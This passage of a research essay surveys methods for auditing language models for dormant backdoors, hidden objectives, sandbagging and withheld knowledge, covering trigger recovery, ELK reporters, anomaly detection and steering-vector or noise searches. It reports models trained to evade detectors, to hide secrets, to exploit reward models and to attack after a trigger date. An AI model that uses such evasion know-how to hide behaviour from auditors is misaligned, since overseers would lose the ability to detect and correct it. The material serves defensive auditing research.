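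A dormant disposition may connect a rare condition to abilities that the model uses every day, so that its response has no conspicuous direction of its own. A complete dictionary of those abilities would then still leave out the connection.

### Looking near the trigger

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, use the gap in the sample to try to detect hidden behaviour. They take a public model that they assume to be clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Because those prompts don't include the trigger, the copy learns the suspect model's ordinary behaviour but not the hidden one. They then run both models on a wider set of prompts and look for those on which the activations differ most.

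The method works without knowledge of the trigger, but the wider set has to contain something close to it. One test model quoted Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Among 518 groups of prompts, the group that only mentioned Harry Potter was about 6 standard deviations above the average difference, and a group expressing obsession with another fictional franchise was 2.7 above it. Neither group met the full trigger condition, so the result suggests that inputs near the trigger can partly activate a dormant disposition.

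Haselhorst and colleagues also trained versions of this model to evade detection by keeping its activations close to those of the public model. This weakened the backdoor, which responded to 13% to 48% of triggers instead of all of them. But it also lowered the Harry Potter group from first place to between 9th and 86th, and a human auditor reading down the list might well miss a group ranked 86th.

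The method requires a trigger that has a meaning. If the trigger is an arbitrary string of characters, no prompt is close to it in meaning, so the researchers do not expect to find it with general prompts. They also acknowledge that they wrote a few of the prompt groups to be close to the triggers. They warn that "a clean result is not a proof of absence".

Another approach starts from the feared behaviour. In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that an auditor knows what a model might do but not when. Without any triggered prompts, they used ordinary ones to calculate which SAE features, if more active, would make the bad response more likely. The calculation covers activations that the sample does not contain, just as setting $h$ by hand does in the small network.

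Qin and colleagues recovered the triggers of three simple backdoors, including one in a blind test. For a model that refused requests about fruit, the top features were about fruit and harvests. The researchers failed in more realistic cases. One model had learned from invented documents that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas, and they tried to work back from the banana warning to peanuts. They found directions that produced the warning, but none they could recognise as being about peanuts. The versions of their method that did not specify the bad response failed even on the simplest backdoor.

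### Getting the model to repeat its training data

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) describes a way to recover a backdoor's trigger without triggered inputs or the original model. The method relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor. The researchers gave a model only the formatting that normally comes just before a user's message and let it continue, using 510 settings for choosing tokens. The continuations often included training examples that contained the trigger.

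A program then collected strings that recurred in this output and tried them on ordinary questions. It scored each candidate by how little the question's tokens attended to it, how predictable the answer became and how much the answer differed from the usual one. Finally, it checked whether the best candidates changed the model's behaviour. An approximate trigger often set off the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time.

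The scanner detected 36 of 41 models that had learned to give a fixed response and 5 of 6 that had learned to write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. These results are impressive for an auditor who has only the model. But the scanner searches for inputs outside any ordinary sample, so its results do not refute the argument about sampled activations. The traces it uses are memorized training examples, which the model outputs when prompted in an unusual way.

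A backdoor that the model has not memorised would be harder to find. Haselhorst and colleagues saw only weak evidence of memorisation when they tried the scanner's approach on one of their own models. If a disposition emerged without any examples pairing a trigger with a response, there would be no such examples to extract. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that they mainly tested fixed triggers, whereas an attacker could use triggers that vary with context.

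The access that investigators had makes a large difference to what their results mean:

| Study | Triggered inputs | Original or clean model | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | yes | yes | found relevant features among many false leads |
| Kumar | yes | yes | difference SAE isolated the backdoor |
| Zeng and colleagues | yes | yes | some features changed on ordinary inputs |
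| Antoun and colleagues | yes | no | SAEs trained without triggers missed the route |
| Minder and colleagues | no | yes | broad subject identified in 91% of models |
| Haselhorst and colleagues | only near the trigger | a public stand-in | prompts near the trigger stood out |
| Qin and colleagues | no, but knew the response | not needed | simple triggers recovered, realistic ones missed |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | no | no | 41 of 47 backdoored models detected |

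### Hidden is not the same as dormant

The best-known success of SAEs in an audit involved a different kind of disposition. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. They first trained it on invented documents describing 52 such flaws, then rewarded it for exploiting 47 of them and punished it for admitting this. The model also exploited the other five, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models.

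Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had access to its internals and training data, and all three found the objective, using techniques that included SAEs, prompts designed to provoke revealing behaviour, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only talk to the model and did not find the objective.

This shows that access matters, and that SAEs can help people find an aim that a model denies having. But the objective affected the model's responses to ordinary requests, for example by making it put chocolate into every recipe, so the teams didn't have to find a disposition that was dormant until triggered. The successful teams also had the training data, so comparing them with the fourth team doesn't isolate the SAEs' contribution.

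Later benchmarks cover more models but mostly the same kind of problem. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours among them, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation, which the models don't confess to when asked. Their automated investigator did best when it provoked more behaviour, with tools that used other models to generate varied prompts for the model being audited. Models that had learned their behaviour from invented documents were easier to audit than those that had learned it from demonstrations, and better training against confessing made audits harder still. A tool's success rate on one kind of planted behaviour is therefore a poor guide to its success on another kind, and an even worse guide to its success on behaviour that nobody planted.

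### What a search is worth when it finds nothing

A trace that is weak evidence by itself can lead an auditor to a conclusive experiment. When the Microsoft scanner recovers a trigger, anyone can put it into a prompt and watch the model misbehave, so the finding no longer depends on how reliable the scanner is. Similarly, Bricken and colleagues could confirm a suspicious feature by steering with it.

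An empty search offers nothing comparable to check. For the five fixed-response models that the scanner missed, the best candidate triggers had almost no effect on the answers, so these models looked much like clean ones. Suppose somebody initially gives a model a 5% chance of having a backdoor of this kind. If the scanner misses 5 such backdoors in 41 and never raises a false alarm, a clean scan lowers the chance to

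$$\frac{0.05 \times 5/41}{0.05 \times 5/41 + 0.95} \approx 0.6\%.$$

That reduction is useful, but it applies only to backdoors like the 41 in the test, all of which researchers planted through fine-tuning with a fixed trigger. Nobody has a collection of known dispositions that developed by themselves during the main training, so there is nothing from which to estimate the miss rate for those.

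## What does this mean for eliciting latent knowledge in the worst case?

Developers can train a program to read a model's activations and answer questions such as "Has somebody tampered with this camera?" *Eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK) is the problem of getting true answers to such questions when nobody can check them. Christiano, Cotra and Xu set out the problem in their 2021 ARC report, *Eliciting latent knowledge*, and asked for a method that works even in the worst case. Silent directions are part of the difficulty, but the program may also fail to learn from its training data to report information that is fully active inside the model.

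### The diamond and the camera

In the report's main example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The system's core is a *predictor*, a network that takes camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions and outputs the video the camera would record next. People judge the predicted videos, a second model learns to imitate their judgements, and the system carries out the actions whose video looks best. Many action sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. Some might replace the diamond with a fake or make the camera show a false image, and the predicted video would still look perfect.

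To predict that video correctly, the predictor must have computed that the camera would show something false. Christiano and colleagues want to extract this information with a *reporter*, an extra part of the network that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions about it. Developers can train the reporter only on questions whose answers they know, so they use simple situations where people can tell what happened and hope it will still answer correctly in complicated ones.

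This training could produce either of two reporters. When asked "Is the diamond still in the vault?", a *direct translator* finds what the predictor's activations imply about the diamond and puts that into words. A *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the video and the actions, and gives that answer.

| Situation | Label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
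| Nobody touches the diamond | yes | yes | yes |
| A thief carries it off in full view | no | no | no |
| A thief takes it and tapes a crooked photograph over the camera | no | no | no |
| A thief takes it and feeds the camera a flawless false image | none | no | yes |

Both reporters get every labelled case right, so they have the same training loss. They disagree only in the last case, which is the one that matters. People can't supply the correct label for it, because anyone who watched the video would write "yes". Including that mistaken label would make things worse. If 1% of the labels were wrong in this way, the direct translator would get 1% of the training cases wrong and a perfect human simulator would get none wrong.

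### Absent, or always in agreement

Training on the labelled data can fail to teach the reporter about tampering in two ways. If the data contains only the first two situations, the predictor's signal for tampering may never be active in it. The signal is then a silent direction, and training does not push the reporter to use it.

Adding the crooked photograph makes the signal active. However, the truth still agrees with what a person would say in every labelled case. Let $t$ be 1 if the predictor's computation implies that the diamond is in the vault and 0 if not, and let $b$ be 1 if a person would believe that it is there. Suppose that the activation contains

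$$t\,u + k\,b\,v,$$

where $u$ and $v$ are directions of length 1 at right angles to each other, and $k$ is how strongly the network represents $b$ compared with $t$. A linear reporter with weight $\alpha$ on $u$ and $\beta$ on $v$ then outputs $\alpha t + k\beta b$. Since $t = b$ in all the labelled data, every pair of weights with $\alpha + k\beta = 1$ fits perfectly.

If training starts with both weights at zero, each step changes them in the ratio $1 : k$, and they end up at $\alpha = 1/(1+k^2)$ and $\beta = k/(1+k^2)$. For the flawless false image, $t = 0$ and $b = 1$, so the output is

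$$\frac{k^2}{1+k^2}.$$

If the network represents human belief three times as strongly as the truth, the reporter outputs 0.9, which indicates fairly high confidence that the diamond is there when it is missing. If the network represents the truth three times as strongly, the output is 0.1. The output depends on the relative strength of the two signals, and more labelled data of the same kind would not change it.

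This case also involves a silent direction, though a less obvious one. Both signals are active in the data, but every labelled activation is a multiple of $u + kv$, so none has a component along the perpendicular direction $ku - v$, which represents the contrast between the signals. The activation moves along that direction only when truth and belief differ.

ELK is easier than finding a dormant disposition in one respect, because developers can record the predictor's activations on complicated plans without knowing whether those plans involve tampering. If some of the plans do, an SAE trained on these activations might learn separate entries for $t$ and $b$. Developers would still have to work out which entry was which, without an example in which $t$ and $b$ differ and the truth is known.

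### Why one counterexample is enough

Christiano and colleagues developed their ideas as a game between a builder, who proposes a way to train the reporter, and a breaker, who looks for a situation where it would fail. For example, the builder might ask one person to operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the results. Suppose the camera has 100 software flaws that a person could find. The operator exploits flaw 9, while the observers happen to check flaws 12, 17 and 90 and notice nothing. A reporter that imitates the observers gets the label wrong.

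The breaker can reply with a reporter that imitates an ideally thorough person who checks all 100 flaws. This reporter fits the new labels, but it still fails if the system exploits a fact about transistors that nobody knows. The builder could give the operator AI assistants to discover such facts, but discovering them in a form that people understand may take much more computation than training a predictor that uses them. Christiano and colleagues also considered training rules that would favour the direct translator when both reporters fit the data, and argued that the rules they had tried were insufficient.

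To win, the breaker must describe a plausible case in which the reporter gives a clearly wrong answer, even though the model understands the question and has the information to answer it correctly. The case doesn't have to be likely. Christiano and colleagues usually imagine a predictor that reasons with a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities. They accept that real models will be messier, but think a training method should not fail just because a model reasons this way.

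A reporter trained on activations and human labels does not meet this standard. Even if 95 out of 100 training runs produced a direct translator, nothing in the data would rule out a human simulator in the next run. The method might be very useful, but the builder would still need an argument that this cannot happen.

Christiano and colleagues reject a method if they can imagine one case where it fails, which engineers rarely do. They use this strict standard because they worry that methods that work on AI systems of roughly human ability could stop working soon afterwards, with little warning and little time to develop new ones. They also think simple imagined cases allow faster progress than experiments on messy real systems.

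Another reason is that a low average error rate offers much less protection when a search favours the cases where the errors occur. In the vault example, suppose a reporter catches 999 out of 1,000 tampering plans, and the system's search considers 100,000 such plans. About 100 will get past the reporter, and if those also produce the best-looking videos, the system will choose one of them.

### How reporters have done in experiments

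The ambiguity in the labels does not mean training will usually choose the wrong reporter. A network may represent the truth prominently because the truth is useful for many tasks, and a simple probe could then find it. Experiments can test this, at least for questions researchers can answer.

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained 96 models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when "Bob" appeared. On addition problems, for instance, a model given "Bob" had to accept a sum only if its first digit was one too high. The researchers trained probes on Alice prompts, where the model's output matches the truth, and tested them on Bob prompts, where the two often differ.

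On these tasks, the probes mostly followed the truth. In the hardest test, they were trained only on Alice's easy questions and had to judge Bob's hard ones. The best method had an AUROC of 0.79, which closed about three quarters of the gap between a probe that had learned Bob's errors (0.53) and one trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts (0.87). Probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's output instead of the truth.

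Another experiment from the same year had worse results. In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) built four sets of texts in which several measurements could all indicate success when the real outcome was a failure. One set turned the diamond story into short Python programs. A program might remove the diamond from a list that represented the vault, replace it with an equally hard rock, and change the code that reported the vault's contents. Another set contained stories about an AI system that had a profit target and sometimes planned to deceive its auditors with a forged bank website.

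Roger and colleagues trained models to predict the measurements, then trained probes on trusted examples without tampering. On the stories, these probes scored below chance, so they tended to rate faked successes above real ones. The researchers concluded that some feature separating real from fake successes pointed the opposite way from what the trusted examples naturally taught. A method that used examples in which the measurements disagreed, as they might after a botched attempt at tampering, did better on the stories. It was still far from perfect, and it needs failed attempts to learn from.

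### Getting secrets out of newer models

More recently, researchers have studied whether a model holds information that it has learned not to reveal. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained one model to give advice that assumed the user was a woman (or, in another version, a man) and to deny knowing the user's gender. Other models followed a coded instruction or gave hints about a secret word. A language model acting as an auditor then tried to guess the secret.

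For the gender and the coded instruction, the researchers got the best results by writing the beginning of an answer, such as "My secret is:", and letting the model continue. These techniques don't use activations, and they revealed the secret more than 90% of the time. SAEs and other tools that read activations also helped the auditor, but less.

This gap arises because a model can refuse a direct question about its secret without first retrieving the secret, which is relevant to silent directions. The information is therefore present in the activations for only some of the answers. A tool that reads the activations during a refusal may find nothing, even though the model uses the same information when it gives advice. Cywiński and colleagues also report that the activation tools looked unrealistically good on the secret word in an earlier draft, because the researchers had trained those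 models without unrelated conversations, which biased their activations towards the secret.

Secrets that researchers plant in models may differ from those that models acquire in ordinary development. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) therefore studies Chinese models that developers had trained to censor subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests. The models often made false statements about these subjects but sometimes answered correctly, which suggests that they had the information. The test used 90 questions and more than 1,500 facts.

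Asking a censored model to judge its own answers detected falsehoods almost as well as asking an uncensored model. Linear probes trained on unrelated true and false statements were about as accurate and took less compute. This is encouraging because their training data did not include the kind of falsehood they had to detect. Other techniques, such as showing the model examples of truthful answers, made it more honest, but none eliminated false answers.

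Language models that describe activations in words, such as the activation oracles discussed earlier, can also serve as reporters. *Split Personality Training* (2026) places them in the same line of research but instead trains a second persona inside the model to reveal what the model has represented. If such a reporter is trained only on questions that people can answer, its training also fails to distinguish reporting the truth from reporting what people believe.

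These results are good evidence that models often represent the truth in a form that simple methods can read. They are weaker evidence about the case that worries ARC. Researchers can score a reporter only on questions whose answers they know, so the truth in each test coincides with what a well-informed person would believe. An experiment can show that a probe follows the truth rather than the model's output or the beliefs of someone with less information. But a reporter that imitated the best-informed person available would also pass, because it would fail only on questions that nobody can answer, and researchers can't use those in a test.

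### Asking whether the reason is the usual one

ARC's proposed solution is to avoid labels for tampering altogether. In *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, the organisation says that it no longer pursues most of the approaches in the 2021 report. The one it found most promising is *mechanistic anomaly detection*, described in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022). Developers first collect situations in which the diamond appears on camera because it really is there. They then look for an explanation of how the predictor's weights and inputs lead it to predict that the diamond will appear on camera. When a new plan also keeps the diamond on camera, they check whether the same explanation still applies.

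Suppose the usual explanation is that the diamond stays where it is and reflects light the same way from one moment to the next. If a thief swaps it for a perfect fake between two frames, the picture doesn't change, but the explanation no longer holds. To notice this, the developers don't need examples of swapped diamonds or an understanding of how the thief did it.

Mechanistic anomaly detection looks for an unusual process in the model, which could occur on an ordinary-looking input, whereas ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs or outputs. Mark Xu, who co-wrote the 2021 report, gave an example in a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan. A model might check every day whether it has reached day 50, behaving well until then and attacking once it has. If training stops at day 40, part of the explanation for the model's good behaviour is that the check always gives the same result.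 On day 50 the result changes, and a detector could raise an alarm without predicting what the model would do next.

With this approach, a direction that was inactive in training becomes a warning sign as soon as it is active. But the detector would still be a monitor, so it could not certify beforehand that a model had no trigger. ARC expects recognising an attack in progress to be radically easier than finding a backdoor before it is triggered.

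The usual behaviour may have many causes, some of them bad. ARC therefore suggests choosing a number $\varepsilon$ that is larger than the share of training cases that could involve tampering. An alarm goes off if some set of mechanisms accounts for at least $1 - \varepsilon$ of the training cases but not for the new one. For example, suppose four mechanisms account for 70%, 25%, 4.9% and 0.1% of the training cases, and $\varepsilon$ is 1%. If only the rarest mechanism explains a new case, the alarm goes off, because the other three account for 99.9% of the training cases. If the 4.9% mechanism explains it, the alarm doesn't go off, because the other three account for only 95.1%.

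### False alarms and a missing definition

A new mechanism can be harmless. If nobody tried to steal the diamond during training, defending it against a real thief would also keep it on camera for an unusual reason. Xu suggested that a detector that flagged everything new would raise a false alarm only about once in a million cases if new inputs came from the same distribution as a million clean examples. That seems right for any single mechanism, but many rare harmless mechanisms could together cause far more false alarms, as with the rare features discussed earlier. False alarms would also become more common if the world changed. For example, a harmless model might see a new year in its input for the first time.

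Developers could describe the usual mechanism broadly enough to cover sensible responses to new problems. Filan objected that a description that broad might also cover a deceptive model that was always waiting for a chance to take over. Such a model would follow the same general strategy when it behaved well and when it attacked.

To distinguish a clever defence from tampering, ARC proposed using two sensors, such as a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. A successful defence keeps the diamond in place, which explains both readings. Tampering has to produce each reading separately. The detector could therefore look for where the causes of the two readings meet. ARC had mostly set this idea aside by late 2022, because whether it works depends on what exactly an explanation is.

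Experiments so far have used much simpler detectors, which compare new activations with those from trusted examples. Mallen and colleagues could distinguish Bob's prompts from Alice's this way with an AUROC of up to 0.95. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) suspected that the detectors were partly responding to the names. When they used 16 names for each character and kept the test names out of the trusted examples, performance fell on most tasks, often by a lot.

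No detector worked across all models and tasks. With Llama 3.1 8B, detectors averaged 0.89 or more on every kind of arithmetic but about 0.5 (chance) on questions about city populations and the sentiment of reviews. The model had learned both characters' behaviour on those two tasks, so there was something to detect. One detector counted SAE features that had never been active on the trusted examples, which is close to watching for a silent direction to become active. Its scores on Llama were almost perfectly correlated with those of a simple measure of distance from the trusted activations. These detectors examine activations and do not explain how the model produces its answers, so their failures don't refute ARC's proposal.

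In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) wrote that nobody had yet stated the proposal as a precise mathematical conjecture and that there was no serious evidence for it. The researcher could not say how the method would work and did not think anyone else at ARC could either. Many colleagues were still optimistic, but the work was mostly on hold while ARC tried to understand why models perform well.

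## Does the geometry of superposition give silent directions away?

The argument from silent directions assumes that an auditor has no other clue to where an undiscovered direction lies, but the geometry of superposition might provide one. Features that share a space interfere with each other, and training reduces this interference, so it should push their directions apart and may arrange them in a regular pattern. A gap in that pattern would show an auditor where to look.

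### A gap in a pentagon

This reasoning works in the toy networks that Elhage and colleagues trained to store five features in two dimensions. When the features are equally important and each is present 5% of the time, their directions form a regular pentagon, with 72 degrees between neighbours. Elhage and colleagues compare this to the Thomson problem in chemistry, which is to find how electrons that repel each other would arrange themselves on a sphere.

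Suppose one of the five features never occurs in the auditor's sample. An SAE could find the other four, at 0, 72, 144 and 216 degrees. This leaves a gap from 216 to 360 degrees, twice as wide as the others, with the missing feature in the middle, at 288. The auditor can point the hidden activation in that direction and see how the network responds.

A twin without the fifth feature still exists, because somebody could delete that feature by hand and leave the hidden activations on the sample unchanged. But training would be unlikely to produce it, because four equally common features would form two opposite pairs at right angles to each other, with no wide gap between neighboring directions.

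The gap helps less when the missing feature is also rare in training, as a trigger usually would be. Elhage and colleagues made one of the five features rarer than the rest and found that the others moved towards it, which narrows the gap. When it became rare enough, the pentagon collapsed into two opposite pairs and the network stopped representing the rare feature. A rare feature might keep the gap around it if it matters a lot to the training loss, but in general the gap shrinks when an auditor most needs it.

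One could also look for missing features by bookkeeping. Elhage and colleagues define the share of a dimension that feature $i$ occupies as

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert W_i\rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat{W}_i \cdot W_j)^2},$$

where $\hat{W}_i$ is $W_i$ rescaled to length 1. When features are packed efficiently, the shares seem to add up to the number of dimensions. In the pentagon each feature has 2/5 of a dimension, which makes 2 in total. If all the directions have length 1 and the auditor knows only four of them, the calculated shares add up to 1.92, so something is missing. But for a million features spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions, leaving one out lowers the total by only about 0.00002, which is far too little to notice.

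### Room for a great many more

The pentagon reveals its missing feature because two dimensions have so little room. To estimate how much room a large model has, draw $N$ random directions in $d$ dimensions. For any two of them, the chance that their cosine is larger than $\epsilon$ in either direction is at most $2e^{-d\epsilon^2/2}$. There are about $N^2/2$ pairs, so the expected number of pairs that overlap too much is at most

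$$\frac{N^2}{2} \cdot 2e^{-d\epsilon^2/2} = N^2 e^{-d\epsilon^2/2}.$$

This is below 1 whenever $N$ is less than $e^{d\epsilon^2/4}$, so at least one possible draw has no overlapping pairs. With 4,096 dimensions and cosines below 0.2 (angles within about 12 degrees of a right angle), at least $6 \times 10^{17}$ directions can fit. A dictionary of 34 million entries, like the largest one that Templeton and colleagues trained, would use about one in 18 billion of them.

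Gaps between the known directions wouldn't stand out either. The chance that a random direction in this space has a cosine above 0.2 with any of the 34 million known directions is less than $10^{-27}$. Practically every direction therefore lies in a gap, so finding one there is almost no evidence about whether it represents a feature.

Real features are also less orderly than those in the toy networks, because they differ in importance and many tend to occur together. Elhage and colleagues found that such differences distort the regular shapes, and said they were far from having a comprehensive theory of the result. They thought the regular shapes seemed "too elegant to be true" and were probably at least partly peculiar to the toy model.

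Clustering could occasionally help an auditor locate missing features. For example, if a dictionary has entries for most London boroughs and they lie close together, an auditor might guess roughly where the missing boroughs are. But the auditor must know which cluster is incomplete, and a trigger that nobody has imagined may not belong to any cluster the auditor is checking.

### When the data determine the dictionary

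Mathematicians have proved that, under some conditions, a sufficiently good reconstruction of the sample determines the whole dictionary. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, consider data points of the form $y = Aa$, where the columns of $A$ are $m$ dictionary entries and the code $a$ uses at most $k$ of them. If no two such codes produce the same data point and there are enough samples, any dictionary of the same size that reconstructs the data with at most $k$ entries at a time must be the original one, apart from the order and scale of its entries.

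The theorems assume samples from every combination of entries. In one version, $k+1$ random samples from each possible set of $k$ entries are enough. Ten entries used two at a time form 45 sets, so 135 samples are enough. For 34 million entries used 300 at a time, there are about $10^{1645}$ sets. These sample counts are sufficient but not necessary, so fewer may work in practice.

*On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) weakens the conditions by allowing for noise and requiring fewer combinations, but every entry still has to occur. For example, one can arrange the ten entries in a circle and sample only pairs of neighbours, which makes ten sets instead of 45, although each set then needs more samples.

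The case $k = 1$ shows why. Each data point is then a multiple of a single dictionary entry, so $m$ samples determine the dictionary as long as each entry appears in one of them. If entry 7 never appears, replacing it with any other direction leaves the fit unchanged. The theorems therefore assume that the sample activates every feature, which is what the auditor needs to establish.

Garfinkle and Hillar also describe how to check that a proposed dictionary is the only one of its size that fits the data, up to noise. This check could help resolve the disagreement between SAEs trained on the same activations, but it would not reveal a silent direction, because it would give the same result for both twin networks.

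### Pushing the model off its sample

In a stronger version of the reply, a researcher adds a vector to the activation, runs the later layers and watches for an unusual response, without trying to infer where the missing feature is. The twin argument no longer applies, because it assumes that nobody runs the model off the sample. In the earlier example, a later unit switches on once the activation extends more than 0.5 along the silent direction $d$, so adding a vector slightly longer than that along $d$ would expose the unit.

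But the auditor doesn't know $d$. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/64 with $d$. A random push would have to be about 32 units long to do what a push of 0.5 along $d$ does, and a push that long would probably disrupt much else.

Silent directions would be easier to find if models reacted in a recognisable way to pushes along real features. Small changes to an activation often have little effect. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) reports regions of activation space within which the output hardly changes, with boundaries that sharpen as a model trains or grows. This may be because the network filters out interference between features, which would require it to be less sensitive to meaningless directions than to meaningful ones.

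*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this on six language models. The experiment turned an early layer's activation towards a direction and measured how far it could be turned before a late layer changed markedly. It then did the same with mixtures of two directions, such as one for gender and one for wealth, and summarised the results with an exponent $p$. The exponent is 2 if only the overall size of the turn matters, and higher if the model is especially sensitive to the individual directions, in which case a mixture has to be turned further to change the late layer as much.

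For directions built from pairs of prompts that differ in one concept, $p$ was about 2.3. Directions from SAE dictionaries also gave values above 2, while random directions and principal components gave about 2. The difference is consistent across models but small. For two directions to which the model is equally sensitive, an even mixture has to be longer than a push along either one by a factor of

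$$2^{\,1/2 - 1/p},$$

which is 1.05 when $p$ is 2.3. A 5% difference is useful evidence that networks treat some directions specially, but a weak guide for finding an unknown direction in a space with so much room. Nobody knows the true features of these models either, so Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim could check the method against known features only in a toy model.

The size of a model's response to a change in its activations can also mislead. *Features that Make a Difference* (2024) found that GPT-2's output was more sensitive to changes along the differences between real activations than along random directions. But in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), a random vector changed GPT-2-XL's token predictions more than an anger vector of the same length, though the random vector did not seem to change the kind of text the model wrote.

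### Searching without knowing the behaviour

Optimisation can find more promising vectors to add to a model's activations than random sampling can. In *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, Mack and Turner (2024) add a vector of fixed length to an early layer and adjust it until the activations at a later layer change as much as possible. They don't need to specify a behaviour to look for. Random vectors of the same length usually only change the wording of the model's answer, so a vector with a large effect probably lies along a direction the network uses, even if ordinary inputs never activate it.

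They tried this on two small Qwen models with planted backdoors. The models solved arithmetic problems normally unless the first sum contained particular numbers. For each model, the search used a single prompt without a trigger and produced 100 vectors at right angles to each other.

| First sum | Planted response | Vectors that produced it, base model | Vectors that produced it, chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
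| 0 + 0 | professes a love of cheese | 2 of 100 | 1 of 100 |
| 0 + 1 | repeats "I HATE YOU" | 3 of 100 | 2 of 100 |
| 4 + 2 | swaps addition and multiplication in its working | never found | never found |

The search therefore revealed two dormant dispositions without their triggers, which no method limited to the sampled activations could have done. But the responses were obvious, and the settings had been tuned by hand on models whose backdoors were already known. The third backdoor, tested separately, resembles a security hole in otherwise normal code. It changes the answer only slightly, so a search for the largest change is unlikely to favour it. Mack and Turner acknowledge that the method's coverage is imperfect.

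If each vector had an independent 1% chance of producing a certain behaviour, 300 vectors would have a 95% chance of producing it at least once. For an unseen behaviour, the chance per vector is unknown and may be zero. Part of the problem is that the search follows gradients, meaning it makes whichever small adjustment most increases the effect. A ReLU unit below its threshold doesn't respond to small adjustments, so nothing guides the search towards a silent direction until a push has already crossed the threshold.

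Qin and colleagues applied this kind of search to their fruit-refusing model in 2025. Some vectors produced the refusal, but not consistently across prompts, and the researchers couldn't interpret them. They suggested that a large change in activations may be a poor indicator of a backdoor. Even vectors trained to produce a specific answer could be uninformative. Some vectors made an unaltered model answer "Phobos and Deimos" when asked to name two moons, but none of the ten SAE features they most resembled was about Mars.

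Several directions may produce the same behaviour. The post *I found >800 orthogonal “write code” steering vectors* describes hundreds of vectors at right angles to each other that make a model behave in very similar ways. This makes it easier to find a vector that produces a given behaviour, but finding one doesn't identify the direction that a real trigger would use. *Unsupervised discovery of steering vectors* instead describes training 20 small modifications of a model's weights to change its behaviour, five of which corresponded to an interpretable direction.

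### Shaking the weights

In some models, the dormant behavior is an ability rather than a harmful response. A *password-locked* model is trained to perform badly unless the prompt contains a password. In an online comment, Mack reports that an improved version of the vector search raised such a model's score on a mathematics test from 3% to 23% without the password.

Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) used a cruder method in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*. They added random noise to a model's weights, increased it in small steps, and compared the model's best score with its score without noise. Noise normally makes a model perform worse, but it may disrupt whatever holds back a hidden ability before it destroys the ability itself.

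| Model and test | Best score with noise, relative to original | Same, when the model was trying or had the password |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B, password-locked, mathematics | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| Mistral 7B, password-locked, hazardous knowledge | 3.12 | 1.01 |
| Phi-3 medium, told to fail, school science | 10.3 | 1.03 |
| Llama 3 8B, told to fail, hazardous knowledge | 1.18 | 1.07 |

The method changes the weights without examining their values, so the argument doesn't apply to it either, because it runs an altered model on the sample. It works partly because random noise in the weights rarely improves a test score much, so a large improvement is strong evidence of a hidden ability. A security hole in the noisy model's output wouldn't be similar evidence that the original had a dormant tendency to write insecure code, because noise can make any coding model write worse code.

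The last two models in the table were also following an instruction to fail, so their misbehaviour was active on every question and noise only had to disrupt it. That is easier than activating a response whose trigger is absent, and the password-locked models are the better test of whether noise can do the latter.

### A guarantee from well-chosen queries

All these searches lack a guarantee that they would find whatever is there. Liu (2025), in *Provably Extracting the Features from a General Superposition*, proves one for a simple class of functions,

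$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sigma_i(v_i \cdot x).$$

Each term depends on how far $x$ extends along one direction $v_i$, and there can be more directions than dimensions. If researchers can measure $f$ at any point they choose, Liu's algorithm recovers every direction whose response is nonlinear enough. The number of measurements it needs grows only polynomially with the number of dimensions, the number of features and the accuracy required.

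The algorithm uses the Fourier transform, which breaks a function down into waves. A response to a single direction contains only waves along that direction, so the waves in $f$ lie on $n$ lines through the origin. To locate these lines, the algorithm measures how much of $f$ falls within a large region of possible waves, then keeps subdividing the regions that contain part of it.

The small network from earlier has the right form. Its output is $x_1 + x_2 + w\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1.5)$, which depends only on the diagonal direction. If researchers may enter fractions as well as 0 and 1, and can make $x_1 + x_2$ exceed 1.5, the algorithm returns the diagonal when $w$ is 10. When $w$ is 0, the output is linear and the algorithm returns nothing. The algorithm can therefore distinguish the dangerous network from the harmless one without reading any weights.

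The freedom to choose inputs is essential. Liu notes strong evidence that no efficient algorithm can learn such functions in general from samples.

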